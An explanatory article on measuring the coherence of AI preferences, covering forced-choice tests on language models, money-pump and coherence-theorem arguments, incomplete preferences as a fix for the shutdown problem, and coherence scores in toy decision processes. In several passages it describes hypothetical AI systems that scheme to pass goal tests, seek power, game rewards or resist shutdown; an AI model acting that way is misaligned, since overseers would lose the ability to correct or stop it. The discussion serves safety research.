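# Measuring the coherence of AI preferences: its relevance to safety and what the measurements detect

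## Preference cycles and the reasons for measuring them

Preference coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent ranking of the options. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since at least the 1950s, and AI safety researchers now measure it in large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model to choose between two options, repeat this for many pairs, and check whether the choices fit a single ranking. Researchers disagree about what the result means for safety. Some see high coherence as a sign that a system may be pursuing goals of its own, while others hold that nobody can trust a system without it.

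Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) give an example of incoherent preferences in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave several models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about self-driving cars, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people and the model has to pick which one to sacrifice. Each pair came up repeatedly, in four wordings and in both orders. One of the models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. Going by those two answers, the model should sacrifice the athlete rather than the old woman, and this should be the easiest of the three choices, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman.

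These three choices form a preference cycle. They violate transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. (Here "prefers" means "picks for sacrifice". If the question were whom to spare, the same cycle would run in reverse.) In this literature, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, which implies nothing about feeling or consciousness. Chawla and colleagues use the word to mean only that a model's behaviour looks as if preference orderings had generated it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also limit their claims to dispositions to choose, so they can leave the question of consciousness aside.

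Cycles matter to the theory because they rule out a utility function. A utility function *U* assigns a number to each option so that *U*(x) > *U*(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. For the three people in front of the car it would have to satisfy

$$U(\text{athlete}) > U(\text{executive}) > U(\text{old woman}) > U(\text{athlete}),$$

and no number is greater than itself. The converse also holds for any finite set of options, given one more condition. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Preferences that are both complete and transitive line up in a ranking (possibly with ties), and then the numbers are easy to supply: give the bottom option 1, the next one 2, and so on upwards. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reserve the term "coherent preferences" for preferences that meet both conditions.

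The numbers record only the order of preference, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same choices as utilities of 1, 2 and 1,000. The size of the gaps matters only when the options include gambles, because an agent that maximises expected utility values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. A model could have no preference cycles and still fail this stricter standard.

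Most researchers collect preferences through forced choices, in which the model must pick one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues give the model two descriptions of the state of the world, ask which it would prefer, and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B". They then swap the descriptions and ask again, because many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick the first (or second) option regardless of content. These choices are stated preferences, because they have no consequences for the model. Wang and colleagues instead test revealed preferences, by having the model carry out the task it picks.

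Some of the apparent completeness of a model's preferences comes from the forced-choice format. The model cannot answer "neither" or "it makes no difference", so the data contain a choice even where the model has no settled disposition. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or state that they are picking at random, and their statistical model includes a separate term for choices that are effectively random.

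Much of the safety argument depends on goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a system reliably steers events towards particular outcomes, including when circumstances change. A system can show either coherence or goal-directedness without the other, though the two are easily confused. For example, a program could store a ranked list of all the Moral Machine characters and, for any pair, print whichever ranks higher. Its choices would never form a cycle, but it would do nothing except print names. A thermostat is goal-directed in that it brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, but it can't answer the questions used to test whether preferences are coherent. Whether coherent choices and goal-directed behaviour go together in language models is an empirical question.

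### What coherence is not

Evidence that a model's values are coherent is not evidence that they are good, or vice versa. Reversing a consistent ranking leaves it exactly as consistent, so a model that ranks saving lives at the top can get the same score as one that ranks it at the bottom. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, list coherence and reasonableness as separate conditions that an agent's values should meet. Reasonable values are those within the range a pluralistic society can accept.

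Coherence is also different from capability. In another of Chawla and colleagues' tasks, a model judges which of two American cities has the larger population. A model that ranked the cities alphabetically would get a large share of the pairs wrong without contradicting itself. Mazeika and colleagues make a related distinction between a system's capabilities, or what it can do, and its propensities, or what it is inclined to do. They study coherence as part of the study of propensities. Coherence might still rise as models become more capable, but that would be a finding about models and would not follow from the definitions.

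Confusing coherence with giving the same answer each time causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose gpt-oss-20b had given its three answers about the athlete, the executive and the old woman without exception over a thousand trials. Its answers would be perfectly repeatable, but they would still form a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues stress that a model can be decisive in every comparison even when its choices don't fit an ordering. A model may also waver between two options that it ranks nearly level, and its choices may still fit one ranking if the wavering is treated as noise. Random utility models, the statistical models that most researchers fit to this kind of data, assume that each option has one fixed score and that choices vary only because of random noise around the scores.

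### Five reasons to measure it

A long-standing worry in AI safety is that a very capable system will pursue a goal its developers never intended and will, for instance, seize power as a step towards it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that this scenario also requires the system to remain a coherent optimiser over a long horizon. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that coherent preferences could lead to goal-directed behaviour. If that is right, rising coherence is an early sign of danger, and some alignment researchers have proposed tracking it during training and stopping the training if it reaches a threshold. One advantage of this measurement is that it does not require knowing what the goal is, whereas a model capable of scheming may also be capable of passing tests that ask directly about its goals.

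This reason holds only if the score predicts steering. Models with higher scores would have to keep working towards the same outcome when someone puts an obstacle in the way or tries to switch them off, while models with lower scores drift or give up. A rule that stops training when the score reaches a threshold would need more than this correlation. The score would have to rise before the dangerous behaviour appears, and it would have to stay low for harmless systems, or the rule would halt training on something no more dangerous than the program with the ranked list.

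**Coherence as a condition of trust.** Ajayi and colleagues start from trust between people, which involves being able to predict roughly how someone will choose from how they chose before. Suppose a model prefers a basic generator to a bicycle, and an excellent generator to a basic one. We would then expect it to prefer the excellent generator to the bicycle. If it chooses the bicycle, its preferences form a cycle, A over B, A+ over A, B over A+ (where A+ is A with more of what makes it desirable), and its first two choices did not help predict the third. On this view, an agent whose choices each look reasonable still does not deserve trust if those choices are unconnected. Ajayi and colleagues think coherence is probably necessary for an agent to act safely outside the situations it trained on.

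The score would therefore have to predict choices that were not used to calculate it. Philosophers have long complained that an analyst can often fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices after the fact, so Ajayi and colleagues build their test around new variations of old options. A model that looks coherent on 500 familiar descriptions but becomes incoherent when given a new one would provide no grounds for trust.

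These two reasons lead to opposite interpretations of the same high score, and the disagreement has practical consequences. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their measure as a reward signal in future work, to train agents to be more coherent. Someone who had adopted a coherence threshold would prepare to stop that training run because the agents were becoming more coherent.

The two readings can both be true, though. A system that consistently ranked its own continued operation above human life would be highly predictable, and it should also be shut down. Which reading applies depends on what the score turns out to predict. If it predicts answers to new questions but is unrelated to steering, a high score is mildly reassuring and the alarm is misplaced. If it also predicts steering, a high score could be reassuring or worrying depending on what the system ranks highest, so someone has to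 check. If it predicts neither, it is of little use to either camp.

**Coherence as evidence that there are values to audit.** Mazeika and colleagues ask whether language models only repeat opinions from their training data or have value systems that shape their decisions. They propose testing this by checking whether a utility function fits a model's choices. They take a good fit as evidence that the model has values that can be studied and changed. Their approach, which they call utility engineering, is to analyse a model's utilities and then change them directly, whereas most current methods only train a model to produce acceptable outputs.

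The argument holds only if parroting produces low scores. It may not, since a model that had absorbed one consistent author's opinions could parrot them coherently. The fitted utilities must also predict what the model does under different wording and in tasks where it acts. Otherwise, an auditor who corrects the utilities may be correcting only answers to a questionnaire. A low score is also ambiguous. Chawla and colleagues argue that cycles can arise when a model mixes several internally consistent rankings. In that case, an auditor who found no single utility function would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to audit.

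**Coherence as a guide to the kind of failure.** Hägele and colleagues want to know how very capable systems will go wrong. They might pursue a wrong goal consistently, or they might be a "hot mess" whose failures resemble industrial accidents and serve no goal at all. To tell these apart, they run a model many times on the same task and split its error in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

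Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. An error incoherence of 0 means the model always goes wrong in the same way, while 1 means its mistakes have no pattern. Error incoherence compares repeated attempts at one task with a known correct result, whereas preference coherence compares choices across different pairs of options and needs no correct result.

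Error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, also separates coherence from capability. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. The larger model is much better at the task, but its error incoherence is 80%, compared with 25% for the small model.

Safety researchers could use error incoherence to decide what to work on. Hägele and colleagues argue that if models seem unlikely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, research on reward hacking (earning the training reward in ways the designers did not intend) and on badly specified goals becomes relatively more important. To guide that choice, error incoherence on test tasks would have to predict what kind of failures occur in real use, where the work is longer and more consequential. The consistent errors would also have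 to be signs of a goal. A model that always fails to convert miles into kilometres has an error incoherence of 0 on that task, even though it isn't pursuing a goal by making the error.

One reason Wang and colleagues give for studying preferences is that a system without stable ones could be open to Dutch-booking, in which someone offers it a series of bets that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Cyclic preferences allow a similar exploit called a money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with C and pays a small fee for each swap, from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C. It ends up with what it had at the start, minus the fees. As AI agents begin to buy and negotiate on people's behalf, this weakness could cost their users money.

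Here the score would have to predict losses, so that agents with more cycles lose more when an adversary trades with them. This would happen only if the agents act on the preferences they state and don't notice the exploitation, and if the adversary can find the cycles. A shopping agent with a dozen cycles in its stated preferences, and a rule against buying back anything it has sold, would lose at most two small fees on a three-way cycle, because the rule would block the third trade.

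## What the coherence theorems do and do not show

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates the money pump with fruit. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to nothing. It starts with an apple and $10.00, and will pay a trader 10 cents to exchange its fruit for one it prefers.

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Money left |
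|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | apple | $10.00 |
| 1 | apple and 10 cents | quince | $9.90 |
| 2 | quince and 10 cents | pear | $9.80 |
| 3 | pear and 10 cents | apple | $9.70 |

The agent has its apple back and is 30 cents poorer. If the trader keeps going, the agent completes 33 such cycles, and the hundredth trade leaves it with a quince and no money. The agent has lost by its own standards, because the money would have bought more fruit. Decision theorists call a strategy dominated when another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Refusing every trade would have left this agent with the apple and all $10.00.

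In AI researcher Steve Omohundro's version, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats, someone wastes money on taxis between three cities. Such examples interested AI safety researchers because they seemed to support the prediction that if capable agents avoid pointless losses, they may also have utility functions.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A ranking of fruit is not enough for that prediction, because real agents act under uncertainty. The relevant preferences are between lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome (a sure apple counts as a lottery too). Write $X \succsim Y$ when the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and $X \succ Y$ when it strictly prefers X. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences between lotteries fit a utility function. Two of their four axioms are the conditions for a ranking, completeness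 and transitivity, applied to lotteries:

- *Completeness.* For any X and Y, either $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$, or both.
- *Transitivity.* If $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
- *Continuity.* If $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.
- *Independence.* If $X \succ Y$, then a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. This holds for every Z and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

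An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *U* such that

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_i p_i\,U(x_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\,U(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under X and Y. The gambles also fix the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Take an agent without cycles that ranks apple above pear and pear above quince, and set *U*(apple) = 1 and *U*(quince) = 0. If it is indifferent between a sure pear and a 70% chance of an apple with a quince otherwise, then *U*(pear) = 0.7.

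Counting cycles tests only transitivity. In the Allais paradox, many people choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. These two choices contain no cycle, but together they violate independence, so no utility function fits them.

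The theorem also does not cover losses, since neither its axioms nor its conclusion involve trades or exploitation. It shows only that an agent that meets the axioms behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility, whatever goes on inside it.

### From avoiding losses to dangerous goals

Omohundro tried in 2007 to derive the utility function from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It remains in use: *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, offers the paid trip round a cycle as a reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility. With the conclusion that safety researchers usually draw from it, the argument goes like this:

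1. If no utility function represents an agent's preferences, then in some situation the agent will follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents behave as if they maximise expected utility.
4. Agents that maximise expected utility pursue goals.
5. Agents that pursue goals very competently are dangerous if their goals differ from ours, because they will gather resources and resist people who try to stop or change them.

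Yudkowsky makes a more careful claim about capable agents. He expects strong optimisation to remove the coherence violations that are easy to find, so that humans could not predict where a much more capable system would violate coherence, though undetected violations could remain.

### Whether incoherence always leads to losses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that nobody has proved the first step. He examines the theorems cited for it and finds that each proves something else.

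| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit expected-utility maximisation | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems, of which de Finetti's is the best known | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss from bets | Any constraint on preferences |
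| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some suitable probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a money-pump argument for each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, but these arguments rely on assumptions about how agents choose. The arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley thinks capable agents could have incomplete preferences, in which case these three arguments would not apply to them.

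Completeness requires that an agent offered X or Y either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having to choose one does not guarantee this. Thornley uses small improvements to distinguish indifference from a lack of preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Neither $X \succsim Y$ nor $Y \succsim X$ holds, so the person's preferences are incomplete.

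In a preference cycle, an agent has a definite preference between every pair of options, but these preferences conflict. A preference gap is the absence of a preference between some options, and the agent's other preferences can still be fully consistent. For example, the person choosing between the egg and the album prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between either of these and the album.

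Someone with gaps in their preferences can still lose money. In a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested, a dealer offers the egg's owner the album in exchange. The owner doesn't prefer the egg, so they may accept. The dealer then offers the egg back for the album plus a dollar, and the owner may accept again, ending up with the egg and a dollar less. But unlike the fruit trader, the egg's owner can refuse either trade without acting against a preference.

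Thornley therefore gives such agents a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one they have already turned down. The owner who gave up the egg will then keep the album rather than pay a dollar to get the egg back. He shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy then rules out B as worse than A. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

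Gustafsson gives a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences require each step. It assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent still has, not on those it has turned down. Thornley replies that this principle alone can't support a prediction about AI, because the prediction also requires real systems to ignore the options they turned down, and they would have a good reason not to. But the details of the agent's policy matter, because an agent that traded only for things it strictly preferred would refuse to swap the egg for the album, and so would miss a later chance to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

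Some commenters on Thornley's post objected to its title. They pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously a theorem about coherence, and one compared the title to a claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. Thornley accepts that people can use the word more loosely, but says the first step of the argument is still unproved. That seems right, and none of these replies supplies the missing theorem. Another objection was that nobody expects a powerful AI to have a perfect utility function, since a violation in a case that never comes up would hardly matter. Thornley answers that he is attacking a weaker claim, that every agent without a utility function follows a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The most substantial challenge was to describe a powerful and economically useful system whose incomplete preferences aren't simply foolish, which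 Thornley attempts in his work on shutdown.

### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

An incoherent agent that is open to exploitation may still be able to avoid losses without becoming coherent. Suppose the fruit trader knows that exactly three offers are coming and reasons backwards from the last. If it reaches the pear, it will accept the apple. So when it holds the quince, its real choice is between stopping with a quince and $9.90 or ending with an apple and $9.70, and it prefers to stop. At the start, then, it is choosing between the apple with $10.00 and the quince with $9.90. It buys the one swap it wants and stops, avoiding the pump even though its preferences are still cyclic. Philosophers have also designed pumps that work on agents with foresight, though these require a more elaborate set of offers.

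Adam Bales argues in *Philosophical Studies* (2025) that, for an advanced AI, the drawbacks of becoming fully immune to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. Most people who take advantage of others do it by lying, knowing more about the market, or threatening violence, rather than by using preference cycles, and having a utility function doesn't protect against those methods.

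Bales also points to successful institutions whose preferences form cycles. Suppose three company directors vote on plans X, Y and Z. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face intense commercial pressure, but many still let boards decide by majority vote. So a high cycle count isn't good evidence that a system is ineffective. A language model that mixes several consistent rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest some do, could produce cycles in the same way.

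Removing the cycles also has disadvantages. Computing expected utilities over a detailed model of the world is intractable, and the effort of making preferences consistent could go into, say, understanding finance better. Bales adds that if an AI with the preferences $A \succ B \succ C \succ A$ designs a successor and repairs the cycle by making it prefer A to C, the successor will spend resources to get A when it could have C. The original AI regards this as a waste because it prefers C to A.

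Bales also finds that the money-pump arguments don't cover violations of continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.0001% risk. That may be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. He concludes only that development will push AI systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, especially in common situations where exploitation is a real threat. That tendency is reasonable to expect, but it doesn't support the claim that any capable system must be coherent.

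### Whether maximising utility means pursuing goals

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, attacked the step from utility to goals. He pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, as long as the function can range over whole histories. Take an agent's policy, the rule for which action it takes after each possible history *h*, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

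The agent scores 1 at every step, and no policy that acts differently does as well. (If the world can end early, the definition must also make one departure from the policy forfeit all later points.) Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) makes the same point with a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a utility function that values exactly those twitches at exactly those moments. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives another of Shah's examples, an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter "A" and, like the twitching creature, isn't steering events toward any outcome.

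The same construction applies to the fruit trader. If it values the history in which it pays three times for an apple above the one in which it keeps its money, it has lost nothing. Grace gives the more ordinary example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller has spent money to end up where they started, but this isn't a money pump, because they wanted the trip.

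So the argument depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, every agent passes the test, including the twitching one, and passing is no evidence about an agent's goals. Preferences can form cycles when outcomes are things like "an apple and $9.70", and avoiding cycles is then some evidence about those goals. But no theorem shows that an agent's preferences are about outcomes of that sort.

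Defenders of the original argument reply that training supplies the missing restriction. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it should remove strategies that run in circles, along with any preference for circular histories. *Math for AI safety* likewise treats reinforcement learning as a source of objectives separate from the coherence theorems. This is a good reason to expect some AI systems to care about results. Shah agrees that such reasons exist, but he objects that they come from how people build AI and not from the theorems.

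Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directedness, but thinks this matters less than it seems, since safety depends on which behaviours are likely. She describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded to get. An observer could invent a utility function that this sequence satisfies, as they could for any behaviour, but the assistant's actual preferences may be quite different. If it really wants a gym membership, better facilities and more money, and weighs them inconsistently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change.

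She expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a strong preference for some peculiar sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue one outcome more strongly. The pressure to change could come from the agent itself, from its developers, or from competition with more coherent agents.

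Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, expects a large enough loss to care about, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. The third condition might not hold, since the fruit trader regards every swap as an improvement and could conclude that losing 30 cents this way is fine. Grace notes that humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also applies only to agents that already have something like preferences about results. It suggests that coherence could strengthen existing goal-directedness, but it doesn't show that a coherent set of answers comes from a goal-directed system.

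The final step, from goals to danger, raises a similar problem. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) that, in certain simple environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps many options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects, among other things, that facts about most possible values are weak evidence of how an agent with particular values will behave. Counting the cycles in an agent's preferences doesn't identify which values it has.

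### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely switch off, that neither blocks nor triggers its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) explains why this is hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists his assumptions, including that the agent has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, plans by reasoning backwards, and doesn't care about the off button in itself. Such an agent acts on its preferences between what will happen if the button works and what will happen if it doesn't. Many agents would expect to achieve more by staying on, so they would favour preventing shutdown.

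Making the agent indifferent to shutdown is a fragile solution. Suppose an investment agent is indifferent between running for one month and earning $100, and running for two months and earning $300. If the two-month earnings rise to $301, the agent prefers the second option and has a reason to keep itself running. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the original options, it can still lack a preference after the extra dollar is added.

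Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. The investment agent would still be useful, because it would prefer earning $120 in one month to earning $100 in one month. But it would have a gap in its preferences between any one-month run and any two-month run. Suppose it could pay $5 to disable the off button, making a two-month run more likely. It would then earn $95 instead of $100 in a one-month run, and $295 instead of $300 in a two-month run. It would end up with less at either length, and it has no preference for the longer run to make up for the loss. It therefore won't pay to disable the button, as long as it also gives no weight to shifts in probability between the two lengths.

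Thornley has suggested that conditional goals may also involve incomplete preferences, for instance when an agent cares which plan it follows only if the plan passes a check. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats incomplete preferences as a requirement for safety. One worry about relying on incomplete preferences is that an agent trained to deal efficiently with obstacles will learn to treat human interference as another obstacle, and will resist shutdown out of habit despite having no preference for a longer run. The gap in the agent's preferences may therefore not be enough to prevent resistance, but it would be deliberate, and it rules out a complete utility function.

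### What this means for forced-choice tests

A forced choice doesn't let the model answer "neither", so it cannot detect a gap in the model's preferences. When the model has no preference, the recorded choice depends on how it picks in such cases.

Suppose the investment agent always chooses $120 in one month over $100 in one month, but tosses a coin when comparing either with $300 over two months. If it is asked once about each pair, a quarter of the time it will choose the $100 over the $300 and the $300 over the $120, which completes a cycle. An agent that tossed a coin for all three pairs would also produce a cycle a quarter of the time. On these three options, a cycle count can't distinguish a deliberate safety feature from random answers.

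If the agent instead habitually picks the longer run whenever it has no preference, its answers form a perfect ranking: two months with $300, then one month with $120, then one month with $100. The gap in its preferences can't be seen in the data, and the agent appears to want to stay on.

Repeating the questions helps detect a gap in the agent that picks at random. It will choose the two-month run half the time against either one-month run, but will always choose $120 over $100. Fixed scores can't reproduce this pattern, because the two even splits would require all three options to have equal scores. A researcher who looked for the pattern, using slightly improved versions of the same option, would have some evidence of a gap, but one who reported only an overall coherence score would count it as noise or inconsistency. Ajayi and colleagues' example of the bicycle and the two generators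 has the same structure, so a model could fail their test because it has a gap there. Developers who rewarded coherence in training, as Ajayi and colleagues propose, might then remove a gap that someone had put there for safety.

### From few cycles to goal-directedness

A low cycle count shows that a set of choices nearly fits one ranking of the options on the test. For a finite record with no cycles at all there will be some utility function that fits, as Afriat's theorem establishes for purchases, but the fit does not reveal what the system cares about. The program that prints Moral Machine characters from a ranked list has no cycles, and its "preferences" concern which name to print. To infer goal-directedness from a low count, one needs further premises about what the preferences range over:

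1. *They range over states of the world.* When the model picks "A", it must be favouring the outcome that A describes, and not a letter or the kind of answer that earned approval in training.
2. *They range over results, whatever the route.* A goal-directed system finds another way to the same result when someone blocks the first. A system that values one exact sequence of steps has no reason to do so. Researchers can build this premise into a model by assumption, as John Wentworth and David Lorell do in a toy theorem, but for a trained system it needs evidence.
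3. *They extend beyond the current exchange.* A translation model could rank every possible translation of a sentence consistently and have no preference about anything that happens after it prints one.
4. *They cover the system's own plans.* Its ranking of described outcomes must carry over to the actions that it believes would bring them about. Otherwise it may rank a cure for malaria above everything else and, when it has the tools to work on one, do nothing.

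## Coherence of policies in small simulated worlds

Forced-choice tests don't show what a system's preferences are about or whether they guide its actions. Researchers can avoid both problems by using simulated worlds small enough to list everything the system could do. They decide in advance which outcomes may have value, then check whether the system's whole policy fits preferences over those outcomes.

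The simulated world is usually a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows each action, and usually a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. Suppose a cleaning robot works in two rooms, A and B, with a door between them. In either room it can stay or go through the door. A policy assigns one action to each room, so there are four policies. The robot can settle in A (staying if it is there, going there if it isn't), settle in B, change rooms at every step, or never move.

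An optimal policy earns the largest possible total reward from every starting state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

Shah's objection to the coherence theorems applies here too, because every policy is optimal for some reward. Constantly changing rooms is optimal if each trip through the door earns a reward of 1, and never moving is optimal if each step spent waiting earns a reward of 1.

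### Allowing value only at the end

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed taking away the rewards along the way, so that only the final state has value. The value of being in state *s* at time *t* is then the value of the best final state the robot can still reach:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s'} V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where *s′* ranges over the states one step away. A policy passes if some assignment of values to the final states makes all its moves optimal. The robot that settles in B passes easily, with a value of 1 for ending in B and 0 for ending in A.

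The robot that always changes rooms fails the coherence test. With one step left, moving from A to B rather than staying is optimal only if ending in B is at least as good as ending in A, and moving from B to A is optimal only if ending in A is at least as good as ending in B. Both conditions hold only if the two endings are equally good. In that case every policy is optimal, so fitting these values doesn't show that the robot is coherent. The robot that never moves fails for the same reason.

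*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, generalises this. A policy chooses inconsistently between two final states if it could reach both from either of two starting points, but it ends in one state from the first and in the other from the second. An optimal policy can do this only if the two final states are equally valuable. These equalities chain together, so if X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. According to the theorem, the policies that are optimal only when all final states have the same value are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states in this way.

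The word "all" makes the test easy to pass. If we add a cellar, C, which the robot can enter from B but never leave, a robot that shuttles between A and B now passes, because its moves are optimal if A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0. It still chooses inconsistently between A and B, but it consistently avoids C. Passing requires only some consistent preference about where to end up, so a policy can pass while choosing inconsistently among most of the options.

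The proof assumes that every action has a predictable result, that the policy can see the full state and the time, and that nothing before the end has value. Wentworth and Lorell expect the proof to extend to nearly optimal policies, where inconsistent choices would show that two values are close instead of equal. Uncertainty about the current state is harder to handle, because the proof fails if the robot can't tell which room it is in.

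The theorem avoids two common objections to coherence arguments, because it doesn't need a trader who exploits the robot and doesn't count every policy as coherent. But some policies fail only because the theorem assumes that rewards depend on the final state. As *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* acknowledges, every policy would pass if rewards at earlier steps could be chosen freely. A security robot that patrols two rooms all night fails the check even though it does exactly what its owner wants, because the owner values the patrol rather than where the robot ends up. Failing the check is therefore evidence only against long-range goals about a final state.

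### Scoring a policy against random rewards

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, wanted a score instead of a pass or fail. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick an action at random for each state. The other is to draw a random reward for each possible move, between −1 and 1, and then solve for a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The coherence of a policy π is

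$$C(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random rewards, solved})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random actions})}.$$

A score of 1 means optimisation produces the policy no more often than chance does. In the two-room world, each policy has a probability of 1/4 under random actions, so we can calculate the scores exactly. The scores below use a discount of 0.9, first with the random rewards attached to rooms and then to moves (including staying put).

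| Policy | Score, rewards on rooms | Score, rewards on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 2 | 1.36 |
| Settle in B | 2 | 1.36 |
| Always change rooms | 0 | 1.17 |
| Never move | 0 | 0.12 |

If the rewards are on rooms, one room is better than the other and the optimal robot settles there. The other two policies are never optimal, which agrees with Wentworth's check. If the rewards are on moves, both trips through the door may have high rewards, and constant room-changing is rated more coherent than chance. The same behaviour can therefore be rated coherent or incoherent depending on where the researcher puts the rewards. Xu, Ngo and Soto allow both options and say that their uniform distributions are an assumption that further work could change.

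Larger worlds have too many policies for this kind of calculation. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, and a tiny change in a reward can change which one is optimal. So Xu, Ngo and Soto estimate the score indirectly. They imagine tossing a coin for each policy: on heads they generate it by solving for a random reward, and on tails by picking random actions. Then they train a classifier to look at a policy and give the probability *q* that the coin came up heads. Because heads and tails are equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

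$$q = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{heads})}{P(\pi \mid \text{heads}) + P(\pi \mid \text{tails})}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C(\pi) = \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

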